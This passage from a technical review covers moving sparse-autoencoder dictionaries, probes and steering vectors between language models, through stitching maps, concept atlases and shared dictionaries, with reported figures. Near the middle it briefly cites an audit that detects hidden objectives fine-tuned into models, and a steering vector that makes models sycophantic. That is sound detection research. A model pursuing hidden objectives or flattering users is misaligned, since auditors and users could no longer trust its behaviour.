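which is about 0.2 for 16,384 directions in 512 dimensions, and slightly less for 4,096. McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But each decoder has to rebuild its own model's activations, so it isn't clear why a rotation would affect only the encoder.

A more likely explanation is that the SAEs all started from the same random values and didn't move far from them. McCann doesn't say how he initialised them, but he trained them on only 65,536 tokens. The narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on about 60,000 times as many. An SAE with at least eight times as many latents as dimensions might reconstruct activations well by adjusting its encoder while its writing directions stay near their starting values.

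Shared starting values can make dictionaries look alike. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the stability of one SAE design, which its developers had presented as unusually stable, to initialisation. Giving ordinary SAEs the same starting directions reduced the distance between their matched dictionaries from 0.200 to 0.112 on Pythia-160m, and from 0.433 to 0.068 on an image model.

McCann's result would be easy to check. If the matches come from initialisation, most matching latents should have the same index in both SAEs, and retraining the SAEs from different random values should lower the cosines to about 0.2. The Procrustes result doesn't depend on these cosines, since it comes from moving a single SAE between models. But if that SAE's writing directions are still mostly random, its good reconstruction after rotation is weak evidence that the models share features.

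### Matching latents between models

An alternative is to train an SAE on each model and match latents by when they fire, which doesn't require shared coordinates. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens had no word in common, and cases in which several latents matched the same one. This typically left about 20 percent of the pairs.

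They then used two measures to test whether the paired latents' writing directions were arranged similarly in both models. SVCCA keeps the main directions of variation in each set, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the sets, and averages those correlations. RSA ranks the distances between all the latents within each model and compares the two rankings. Stretching the space can change the RSA score a lot but has little effect on the SVCCA score.

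Lan and colleagues compared features from layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B with features from layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B and found an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195. Both scores fell below 0.01 when they shuffled the feature pairs, so the similarity is real. The gap between the two scores suggests that the models arrange the same concepts somewhat differently, so a linear map that can stretch the space might work better than a rotation for carrying features from one model to the other.

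Lan and colleagues also compared two successive generations, Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B. In the middle layers, SVCCA similarity was 0.66 for latents about people and roles and 0.60 for latents about emotions, compared with 0.15 and 0.12 for shuffled pairs. For latents about countries it was 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, but there were only 21 of these latents, so the difference could be due to chance.

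These scores show that latents which fire on the same words tend to have similar relationships to one another in both models, but they cover only the pairs that passed the filters, not the other 80 percent or so. The correlations for the Gemma models came from 22,500 tokens. A latent that is active on one token in a thousand would have fired about 22 times, so some rare latents may have been matched with the wrong partner. Because the method compares activity token by token, Lan and colleagues could use it only on models with the same tokenizer.

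### Two SAEs on one model also disagree

Some of the unmatched latents may not reflect differences between the models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting values. They paired latents one-to-one using the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes the average similarity, once for the detecting directions and once for the writing directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

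SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on one MLP of Pythia-160M shared only 42 percent of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Even across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and more latents active at once reduced it. SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of latent values overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

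Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima in the SAE's loss. Even a successor with the same geometry as its predecessor would therefore get a different dictionary. Suppose a laboratory has labelled 131,000 latents and trains a new SAE of the same kind from scratch. Even if the model had not changed, the laboratory might be able to carry over only about 39,000 labels by one-to-one matching, and would need new labels for the other 92,000 latents.

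Some of the missing latents are meaningful. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted the latent's activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The closest available partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10.

On average, though, the latents that reappear matter more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. A latent had about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the dictionaries are smaller and the test compares only writing directions. Most latents reappeared either almost always (stable) or almost never (unstable). Gerasimov and colleagues then deleted some latents,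 removing four times as many unstable ones as stable ones because unstable latents fire less often. Deleting unstable latents barely affected reconstruction or prediction, while deleting stable ones did much more damage.

As a group, the unstable latents occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, but each SAE divides it up differently. Suppose a model represents colour in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct any colour, but each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest match in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared.

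A laboratory that expects to match dictionaries later can prepare by training SAEs with more stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and was competitive on SAEBench. This method requires training several SAEs first. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a possible shortcut, a classifier that predicts which latents are stable from six statistics that don't depend on the model's width. The classifier transfers to larger models and to another model family. *Aligned Training* (2026) improves stability during training by tying the direction each latent detects to the direction it writes.

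Another option is a much smaller dictionary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), SAEs with 15 latents, each describing a type of reasoning step, matched 93.3 percent of the time across five seeds. A dictionary this small is far too coarse to replace a full suite, but it might be enough to track a few broad kinds of behaviour.

A close match in direction doesn't guarantee that two latents do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends deleting each latent in turn and comparing the effects on the model's output. It also recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have a high cosine similarity. A laboratory has good reason to do this when reusing a label for a safety-relevant latent.

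The disagreement between seeds limits how well a laboratory can match two separately trained dictionaries. This limit doesn't apply if the laboratory moves the old dictionary into the new model, because it then reuses the same latents rather than training a second SAE. The laboratory does need an accurate map between the two models' activations.

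## Translating an SAE into another model with a linear map

Chen and colleagues mapped activations between models with affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and then add a constant vector. Unlike a rotation, an affine map can stretch the space and connect models of different widths, for example by turning an activation with 2,304 entries into one with 3,584. Researchers call such a map a stitch because it can join the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another.

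Chen and colleagues stitched Pythia-70m to 160m, GPT-2 small to medium, and Gemma 2 2B to 9B to test whether an SAE trained on the smaller model could be useful on the larger one. A laboratory that moves to a new generation of models has the same problem, but these pairs are an easier case because the models in each pair come from one family and share a tokenizer.

### Training the maps

To pair the layers, Chen and colleagues chose a layer of A, compared its activations with those of each layer of B using SVCCA, and took the layer with the highest score. This matched layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, for example. They then ran the same web text through both models, up to 92 million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, and recorded the two activations for each token, h_A and h_B. On these they trained one map up from A to B and another down from B to A:

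$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow \qquad\qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

Activations are row vectors here, so matrices multiply them from the right. The loss has four terms, each a mean squared error:

$$\begin{aligned} L = {} & \text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(h_A),\, h_B) + \text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(h_B),\, h_A) \\ & + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\, h_A) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\, h_B) \end{aligned}$$

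The first two terms make each map accurate. The last two penalise the error from mapping to the other model and back, so the maps nearly invert each other. They can't be exact inverses because B has more dimensions than A. Chen and colleagues set α to 1.

Each stitch was tested by running text through the lower layers of one model, mapping the activations, and running the upper layers of the other model on the result. On their own, GPT-2 small has a prediction loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77. Stitching from small to medium gave a loss of 3.08, so the stitch preserved almost everything the small model had computed. The other pairs did worse. Stitching from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, which is higher than the 2B model's own loss of 2.52 and 39 percent above the 9B model's 2.36. The corresponding increase for Pythia was 27 percent.

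### Deriving the translated SAE

In row-vector form, the original SAE on model A is

$$\text{SAE}_A(h_A) = \sigma(h_A W_e + b_e)\,W_d + b_d$$

To use it on B, we can map B's activation down to A, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Substituting the two maps gives

$$\hat{h}_B = \big[\sigma\big((h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow)W_e + b_e\big)\,W_d + b_d\big]P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$$

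Multiplying out the brackets inside and outside σ gives

$$\hat{h}_B = \sigma\big(h_B\,\underbrace{P_\downarrow W_e}_{W_e'} + \underbrace{b_\downarrow W_e + b_e}_{b_e'}\big)\,\underbrace{W_d P_\uparrow}_{W_d'} + \underbrace{b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow}_{b_d'}$$

This has the form of an ordinary SAE on B, so it runs without model A or the maps once the four new sets of weights have been computed. Each latent keeps its index, and σ doesn't change, so a JumpReLU SAE keeps its thresholds. P↓ and P↑ change the directions, while b↓ and b↑ change only the biases.

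The new directions can't span all of B's space. Every detecting direction is a column of P↓W_e, so it is a combination of the columns of P↓, and P↓ has only as many columns as A has dimensions. The writing directions have the same limit because they are combinations of the rows of P↑. Suppose A has one dimension, B has two, and P↓ is the column (0.6, 0.8). Every translated latent then detects some multiple of (0.6, 0.8). If B represents a concept along (0.8, −0.6), the dot product is zero, so no translated latent responds to the concept, however strong it is. For the Gemma pair, the translated latents can't detect anything in at least 1,280 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions.

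The table shows how the SAEs performed before any further training. The round-trip column gives the rise in loss when B's activations are mapped into A's activation space and back without passing through an SAE.

| Pair | FVU on A | FVU on B, translated | Rise in loss on A | Rise in loss on B, round trip only | Rise in loss on B, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to 160m | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.16 |
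| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

FVU at least doubles in every case, so the translated SAEs are poor replacements for native ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the missing dimensions partly explain this. They can't be the main cause for GPT-2, because the round trip passes activations through the same smaller space and adds only 0.04 to the loss. The SAE probably fails because the mapped activations differ from the ones it was trained on. The round-trip penalty might increase this difference, since it rewards the downward map for storing information about B in directions that A seldom uses, and A's SAE would discard that information. For Gemma, the original SAE's error and the round trip together account for almost all of the damage.

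### Starting a new SAE from the translation

The translated SAE works better as a warm start. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160m from translated and from random weights. The translated start needed 30 to 50 percent fewer operations to reach around 90 percent explained variance, even with the operations for the stitch included. The abstract of the conference version, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), gives the upper end of this range as "50% cheaper training runs".

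The stitch takes about 1 percent of the operations in a full training run for an SAE with 32,768 latents. That number of operations doesn't fall when the SAE is smaller, and for the narrowest dictionaries it exceeded the number saved. The count also excludes the work of generating activations, which must already be on disk for both models. A laboratory that has deleted its old activations would have to run the old model again, and one that stores the new model's activations for a whole suite of SAEs wouldn't recover the resources this takes by ending one SAE's training early.

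The saving also depends on already having an SAE for the smaller model. Training that SAE took about two thirds as many operations as training one for Pythia-160m, so if a laboratory had to train both, translation would reduce the total by roughly 17 to 29 percent. If a new model's predecessor already has a suite of SAEs, the full 30 to 50 percent would apply, provided that the result holds between generations.

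The advantage of starting from translated weights may not hold at larger scales. Chen and colleagues fitted a curve of the form L = AC^(−β) to the reconstruction error L reached with C operations. For Pythia, β was 0.16 from random weights and 0.14 from translated ones, and for GPT-2 it was 0.15 and 0.10. In both, the error falls more slowly from the translated start, so its advantage shrinks as the training budget grows, and the two curves would eventually cross. The fits are rough and leave out the error that no amount of training removes, so they can't be used to predict where the curves cross. But Gemma 2 9B is nearly sixty times the size of Pythia-160m, and its SAEs took far more training, so the advantage could be smaller or absent there.

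Dead latents also carry over, and SAEs trained from translated weights ended up with more of them than SAEs trained from random weights. Chen and colleagues had turned off the extra loss term that revives dead latents, to make operations easier to count. Restoring it might fix this, but they didn't test it. The writing directions rotated less during training from translated weights than from random weights, which suggests that many started closer to their final positions. But Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the old labels were still accurate after the further training.

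### Which latents translate well

To compare individual latents, Chen and colleagues multiplied each latent's strength on a token by how much its writing direction raises the score of the actual next token. They then correlated this product for the original latent in A with the same product for its translation in B. A high correlation means the two latents fire on similar text and change their models' predictions in similar ways.

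They divided the latents into structural and semantic ones by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but unrelated content. A latent for the last comma of a list fires on both "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" and "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish", so it counts as structural. A latent for food fires only on the first sentence, so it counts as semantic. The method misclassifies some latents, such as one for the word "But", which would count as structural because the rewriting leaves that word unchanged.

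In the GPT-2 pair, structural latents translated fairly well throughout, while semantic ones tended to translate either very well or badly. The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed a similar pattern. One likely reason is that structural latents fire more often and account for more of the variance, so the stitch's loss favours them. This is a drawback for safety work, where the latents of interest are usually semantic and often fire rarely.

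A latent can also keep its original role and gain another. Chen and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 small that turns down an attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens. After translation to GPT-2 medium, the latent still turned down one head but also turned up another.

### Translated probes and steering vectors

A probe on model A takes the dot product of h_A with its weights w. Replacing h_A with h_B P↓ + b↓ gives a probe for B with weights P↓wᵀ and an adjusted bias. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70m and translated them to Pythia-160m this way. On average across eight SAEBench datasets, the translated probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160m.

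They also tested probes that use between 1 and 50 SAE latents instead of the whole activation. Without retraining, these probes beat probes on randomly chosen latents on most datasets, but did poorly at recognising programming and human languages. Refitting the classifier on the same translated latents made the probes perform almost as well as those on a native SAE, so the latents still carried the information, but the old weights and cut-offs no longer suited them.

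Chen and colleagues used P↑ to translate the language-switching steering vectors described earlier from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, then counted how often the 9B model answered 163 English prompts in the target language. They set the steering strength by running target-language text through the 9B model, so the transfer still needed some data from the new model. The table shows 8 of the 20 languages.

| Language | Native 9B vector | Vector translated from 2B |
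|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% |

Over all 20 languages, the native vectors succeeded 32 percent of the time and the translated ones 22 percent. This comparison makes translation look better than it is, because the native vectors failed on several languages, including French, for which the same method worked well on the 2B model. On the ten languages where the native vector worked more than 20 percent of the time, the native vectors averaged 58 percent and the translated ones 20 percent.

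Translation worked better for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the mostly English collection on which Chen and colleagues trained the stitch, so training it on more varied text might help. A mismatch with the training text could also explain their weaker results when they steered chat models to follow formatting instructions. They computed the steering vectors at the end of a prompt, next to conversation markers that were absent from the stitch's training text.

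### Mapping a new model onto a labelled atlas

A laboratory that mainly wants to find and steer known concepts may not need an SAE for the new model. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) maps a new model directly onto the labelled latents of an existing SAE, which it calls a Concept Atlas. The atlas is a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and the new models include GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

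They ran 500,000 short passages, about 15 million tokens, through both models. For each passage they kept only the highest value each neuron or latent reached. Tokens therefore don't have to be paired up, so the models can have different tokenizers. Like McCann, they then fitted an orthogonal map, but between the new model's neurons and the atlas's latents. Each row of the resulting matrix T describes one neuron as a mixture of atlas latents.

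To find Llama neurons that respond to chess, a researcher makes a query vector with a 1 at the atlas's chess latent and 0 everywhere else, then computes its cosine similarity with every row of T. In Puri and colleagues' example, the best-matching neuron in one Llama layer fires on passages of chess moves. The list of similarities has one entry for each neuron, so it can also be used as a steering vector.

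The matches are informative but far from exact. For 100 random atlas latents, Puri and colleagues used the map to rank passages by how strongly each should activate the latent, then scored the rankings by average precision. The score is 1 if all the passages that activate the latent rank above the rest, and about 0.046 for a random order. The orthogonal map scored between 0.36 and 0.49 on most models and layers. Fitting the map on a tenth of the data lowered the score on one Llama layer only from 0.49 to 0.46.

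The orthogonal map looks much better in a second test, where it started from generated text about a neuron's concept and ranked the right neuron first almost every time (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 out of 1). But this test covers only 454 neurons in one Llama layer, chosen because they had reliable descriptions and responded strongly to the generated text. Puri and colleagues report a random score of 0.015, which is what one would expect from ranking 454 candidates, so the method apparently ranked only those neurons and not the thousands of others in the layer.

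The steering score measures how much of the possible increase in on-topic text each vector achieved at its best strength. Averaged over five Llama layers, translated vectors scored 32 and native vectors scored 38. Both kinds of vector in this comparison were built from example texts for each concept, so it tests the map but gives little evidence about steering from labels alone.

Puri and colleagues put the reduction in compute at "one to two orders of magnitude". They don't measure it, though fitting the map uses over 500 times fewer tokens than training one of the wider Gemma Scope SAEs. Unlike an SAE, the result can't split the new model's activations into latents, and a search can find only concepts that the atlas contains. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) addresses the second problem by adding latents for whatever a shared atlas fails to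 explain. When researchers fine-tuned hidden objectives into a Mistral and a Qwen model, the top-ranked extra latent revealed the objective in all six tests.

Chen and colleagues chose affine maps, while Puri and colleagues found that an orthogonal map beat linear regression. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) helps explain the difference. Between language models trained separately on different languages, affine maps gave a lower squared error than rotations (0.44 versus 0.69), but rotations were better at retrieving the matching item, probably because they preserve angles. So an affine map seems better for moving SAE weights, which have to reconstruct activations, while a rotation seems better for searching by concept.

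### Other families and larger models

Several of the 2026 studies considered here test linear maps between model families, but none repeats the Pythia training experiment on a larger model. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) fitted maps between Llama-3.2-3B and nine other models. They used each map to predict an activation, then looked for the matching text among 4,096 candidates. They found it at least 98 percent of the time for Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B, Falcon3-3B and OLMo-2-7B, but less than 5 percent of the time for the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B.

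Even the successful maps explained only 35 to 44 percent of the variance, which is enough to recognise a text but would leave a translated SAE with a large error. The failures may also depend on how the researchers fitted the map. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear maps among four models of about 1 billion parameters from different families, including a Gemma 3, and explained 61 percent of the variance on average. A laboratory can run a check like Kim and colleagues' before translating an SAE, since the check needs only 40,000 pairs of activations and no labels.

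A linear map can fit well and still produce activations that the receiving model can't use. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. When they replaced the larger model's own activations with the mapped ones, the share of its answers containing the right one fell from 8.8 percent to 0.3 percent. The mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised the share only to 0.8 percent. This is weaker evidence against stitching than it first appears, because the larger model was already bad at the task and the map had been fitted to activations scaled to length one.

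Researchers can also translate SAE directions from a small model into a much larger one for the narrower purpose of describing them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) maps directions from 1B and 4B models into a 27B model that has learned to describe such directions. This improved the descriptions of the 1B model's directions but not the 4B model's.

Kim and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a larger cross-family test of a reused SAE. They gave each of four compatible models one linear map into a common space and another out of it, added small nonlinear networks shared by all the models, and trained one SAE in that space. They then attached OLMo-2-7B by training only its two maps. When OLMo and one of the original models were given the same text, about 60 percent of the latents active in either model were active in both, which matches the overlap among the original four.

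Splicing the shared SAE into OLMo raised prediction loss by 0.40, compared with 0.13 for an SAE trained on OLMo alone. Kim and colleagues say this retains 94 percent of the native SAE's usefulness, but they define zero usefulness as the result of deleting the activation, which raises the loss by 4.5. Some of the added loss may come from the common space, which has 3,072 dimensions, compared with OLMo's 4,096. Mapping ten more models with up to 14.8 billion parameters into the space also succeeded, as judged by matching texts, though most belong to the same families as the original four.

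## One dictionary for several models

An SAE translated from one model to the next has the flaws of both the original dictionary and the map between the models. A laboratory could instead train one dictionary on several models at once, freeze it, and fit only a connection between it and each new model. If this works, each latent responds to the same concept in every connected model, so its label has to be written only once.

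Models of different widths can't share directions, so in most of these designs a shared latent is a number with separate encoder and decoder directions in each model. Another option is to map every model's activations into a common space and train one ordinary SAE there.

### Earlier shared dictionaries

The crosscoders described earlier are the simplest shared dictionaries, but using one on a single model means running the others too, because each latent's value depends on activations from all of them. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, removed this requirement for three image models. At each training step, they picked one model at random, used its encoder to compute the latent values, and used each model's decoder to reconstruct that model's activations from those values. After training, any one model's encoder can compute the latent values alone.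 But this design, known as USAE, does not explicitly require the three encoders to activate the same latents for the same picture.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) added such a rule. It sums the latent values from all the encoders before picking the top K, so every model uses the same latents, though their strengths can differ between models. On a collection of labelled photographs, agreement between models on the latents' concepts was 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for USAE. However, choosing the latents this way again requires running every model.

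In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder with 131,072 latents on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Earlier published crosscoders for language models had compared a model only with its own fine-tuned version. To check that the shared latents corresponded across the two models, they took a steering vector that makes Llama sycophantic and found the latents whose Llama writing directions were most similar to it. They then averaged those latents' Qwen writing directions, weighted by that similarity. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. No single latent was close to the original vector (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the translation drew on several latents.

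Unlike USAE and SPARC, SharedSAE has a procedure for adding a new model while keeping the dictionary fixed, which makes it more relevant to a laboratory that expects a series of models.

### How SharedSAE works

The first problem is pairing activations from models with different tokenizers. One tokenizer might keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9". Ognev and colleagues extended a procedure from Jiralerspong and Bricken from two models to any number. Every model's tokenizer is applied to the same text. Where the tokens differ, the procedure keeps adding tokens to whichever model's stretch of text is shortest until all the stretches match. It then keeps each model's activation at the last token of the stretch.

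Matching tokens across models is nearly always easy on English web text, where 93 percent of the matches needed only one token per model. The few failures mostly involved scripts such as Khmer and Hebrew, or very long numbers, so matching could work less well on multilingual text.

Each model m has its own encoder, which turns its activation into a list of latent values a_m. The models then choose together which 128 latents to keep, in what Ognev and colleagues call a vote:

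$$I = \begin{cases} \text{TopK}\left(\displaystyle\sum_{m=1}^{N} \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right) & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2} \\[2ex] \text{TopK}(a_u),\ \ u \text{ a random model} & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

Here I is the set of chosen latents and N is the number of models. Dividing by the length ‖a_m‖ gives every model equal weight. Suppose there are three models and two latents, and only one latent can fire. The first model has large activations and gives the values (300, 100), while the other two each give (1, 3). Adding the raw values gives (302, 106), so the first latent is chosen because of the first model alone. Dividing each model's values by their length before adding gives about (1.58, 2.21), so the second latent is chosen, which has the larger value in two of the three models.

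Typical activation lengths in the four models differ by up to three orders of magnitude, so when Ognev and colleagues used raw values, Gemma accounted for 93 percent of the vote.

The second line of the rule prepares each model to be used alone. On half of the training steps, one model, picked at random, determines the latents for all of them. In an early test without this procedure, Gemma scored 0.155 when it determined its own latents, compared with 0.727 when training included the procedure.

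The loss rewards each decoder for reconstructing its own model's activation, both from that model's latent values and from every other model's. If e_ij is the error when model j's decoder works from model i's latent values, the loss is

$$L = \underset{j}{\text{mean}}\; e_{jj} \;+\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\; e_{ij} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{32}L_{dead} \qquad\text{with}\qquad e_{ij} = \frac{\|x_j - \hat{x}_{ij}\|^2}{\|x_j\|^2}$$

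Here x_j is model j's activation and x̂_ij is its reconstruction. When i and j are different models, the latent values are rescaled to suit model j. The e_jj term covers ordinary reconstruction, and L_dead revives dead latents. The e_ij term, which covers reconstruction between models, is mainly what makes a latent mean the same thing in every model. Removing it barely changed ordinary reconstruction but reduced explained variance for reconstruction between models from 0.602 to 0.042.

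### How closely the models agree

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE with 32,768 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, at a layer about 85 percent of the way through each. When latents were selected separately for each model, it explained 0.803 of the variance on average, or 96.6 percent of the 0.831 that separate SAEs achieved. On the same data, their versions of the earlier designs, USAE and SPARC, reached 0.760 and 0.613. SPARC did especially badly on Gemma.

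Replacing a model's activations with SharedSAE's reconstructions also raised prediction loss only slightly more than using reconstructions from separate SAEs. However, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was about 20 percent higher with SharedSAE, so the loss doesn't reflect all of the damage.

Latents in a shared dictionary agree much better across models than latents from separately trained SAEs. The median correlation between two models' values for the same shared latent was 0.785, compared with about 0.43 between latents in one model's separate SAE and their best matches in another model's SAE. The same matching gave 0.77 for two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different random starts, so sharing a dictionary gives about as much agreement between different models as matching gives within one model.

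SharedSAE's training rewards this kind of agreement, so the correlations could overstate how much the models have in common. Label tests are more independent. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents, gave each a single label, and scored that label in every model. Only 10.6 percent of the label-and-model pairs reached their threshold for a clear label, though the separate SAEs did no better, at 4 to 10 percent. Labels that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1 across all four models.

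In another test, labels written separately for each model described the same concept for 88 of 90 latents. The researchers chose most of them from latents that already behaved alike across models, so the rate for a typical latent is probably lower.

A latent's effects are less consistent between models. Ognev and colleagues scored each labelled latent on how well it reflects the input and how strongly it affects the output. Between models, these scores had correlations of 0.52 and 0.48. They also strengthened the same latent in each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The lists for two models typically overlapped by 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. Some of the difference is only in wording. For example, a latent for rock layers raised the scores of English geological terms in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

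Steering tests gave similar results. Strengthening 12 labelled latents made all four models write more about the labelled concepts on average, but latents that detect particular tokens, such as month names, had no such effect. A shared label is therefore better evidence of which text activates a latent than of how each model uses the latent.

### Attaching a new model

To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the encoders and decoders of the existing models and train a new pair for the added model. The existing models jointly determine which latents should fire on each piece of text, but on half of the training steps the new model's encoder selects them instead. They tested this by training a dictionary on three of their four models and then attaching the fourth, repeating the process with each model left out in turn. They also attached three other models to the full four-model dictionary.

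| New model | Models in the frozen dictionary | Explained variance relative to its own SAE | Relative to a fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | The other three | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | The other three | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| OLMo-2-1B | The other three | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 1B | The other three | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | All four | 0.97 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | All four | 1.006 | Not reported |
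| Hunyuan-1.8B | All four | 1.010 | Not reported |

The third column appears to compare each new model with an SAE that had the same short training. Values slightly above 1 probably reflect small differences in training, and don't mean that the frozen dictionary is better than a new one. The last column compares the four left-out models with the fully trained SAEs that averaged 0.831, and there they reach only 0.94 to 0.96.

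Qwen3.5-2B is the most useful case for a laboratory with a new generation of models, because it succeeds a model already in the dictionary and has a different design. Three quarters of its layers use linear attention, which takes less compute to move information between tokens. When Qwen3.5-2B was used alone, the dictionary explained 0.779 of the variance if training had included steps where latents were chosen from that model's activations only, and 0.349 if it had not.

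Ognev and colleagues also tried using a fitted linear map, much as Atlas-Alignment does, to pass new models' activations through the old Qwen3 encoder and decoder. For Qwen3.5-2B, this reached only 0.67 of the explained variance of the model's own SAE, compared with 0.97 for a trained encoder and decoder. The median correlation between latents fell much less, from 0.784 to 0.757. A linear map may therefore be good enough for looking up labels, even when its reconstructions are too poor to replace the model's activations.

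### What the attachment saves

The new encoder and decoder are as large as an ordinary SAE's. For a model whose activations have 2,048 entries, they contain 2 × 2,048 × 32,768 ≈ 134 million weights. The attachment makes eight passes over 3.9 million matched positions, or about 31 million activations in all. Ognev and colleagues give no operation count, but by the six-operation rule, training this pair takes

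$$6 \times (1.34 \times 10^{8}) \times (3.1 \times 10^{7}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{16}$$

operations. An ordinary SAE of the same width takes just as many for the same number of passes, so SharedSAE saves nothing on training. If the old encoders recompute their votes on every pass, they add about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. The whole job is still small. Attaching one of the left-out models took 45 to 49 minutes on a single GPU, and attaching Qwen3.5-2B took 67.

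The laboratory saves computation by reusing the old labels. Labelling 32,768 latents from scratch would take about 66 million input tokens, at the 2,000 per label estimated earlier. If the labelling model uses 100 billion parameters per token, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 500 times as many as training the new encoder and decoder. The laboratory would still need to check a sample of labels on the new model, and it would save less if most of the old labels were already unclear.

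Attaching the new model also requires the old models' activations. If the laboratory keeps these on disk, it doesn't have to run the old models again, because the procedure records where each matched position falls in the original text. For the four models here, 4 million positions at 32-bit precision take about 117 gigabytes. But if the laboratory attaches the new model using different text, such as conversations, it has to run the old models on that text.

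These tests are all small. The models have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the main results come from one layer of each. In an earlier, smaller experiment about halfway through the models, the four-model dictionary reached 0.92 to 0.96 of the separate SAEs' explained variance. The 3.9 million training positions are about a thousandth of the number used for the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs. More text might improve both the shared and the separate SAEs and change the gap between them.

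### Connecting models through a common space

Kim and colleagues leave the SAE itself unchanged. Their Universal Activation Bus is the 3,072-dimensional common space described earlier, where one SAE or probe can serve every model. For an activation h from model m, the maps in and out are

$$z = \Phi_{in}\big(A_m^{enc}\,N_m(h)\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = N_m^{-1}\big(A_m^{dec}\,\Phi_{out}(z)\big)$$

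N_m puts the model's activations on a standard scale and reduces the correlations between their entries. A_m^enc and A_m^dec are linear maps specific to the model, and Φ_in and Φ_out are small networks that all the models share.

The first four models train these parts together. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models, and it also pulls different models' versions of the same text together in the common space. Kim and colleagues then freeze everything, and a new model u trains only its own two linear maps:

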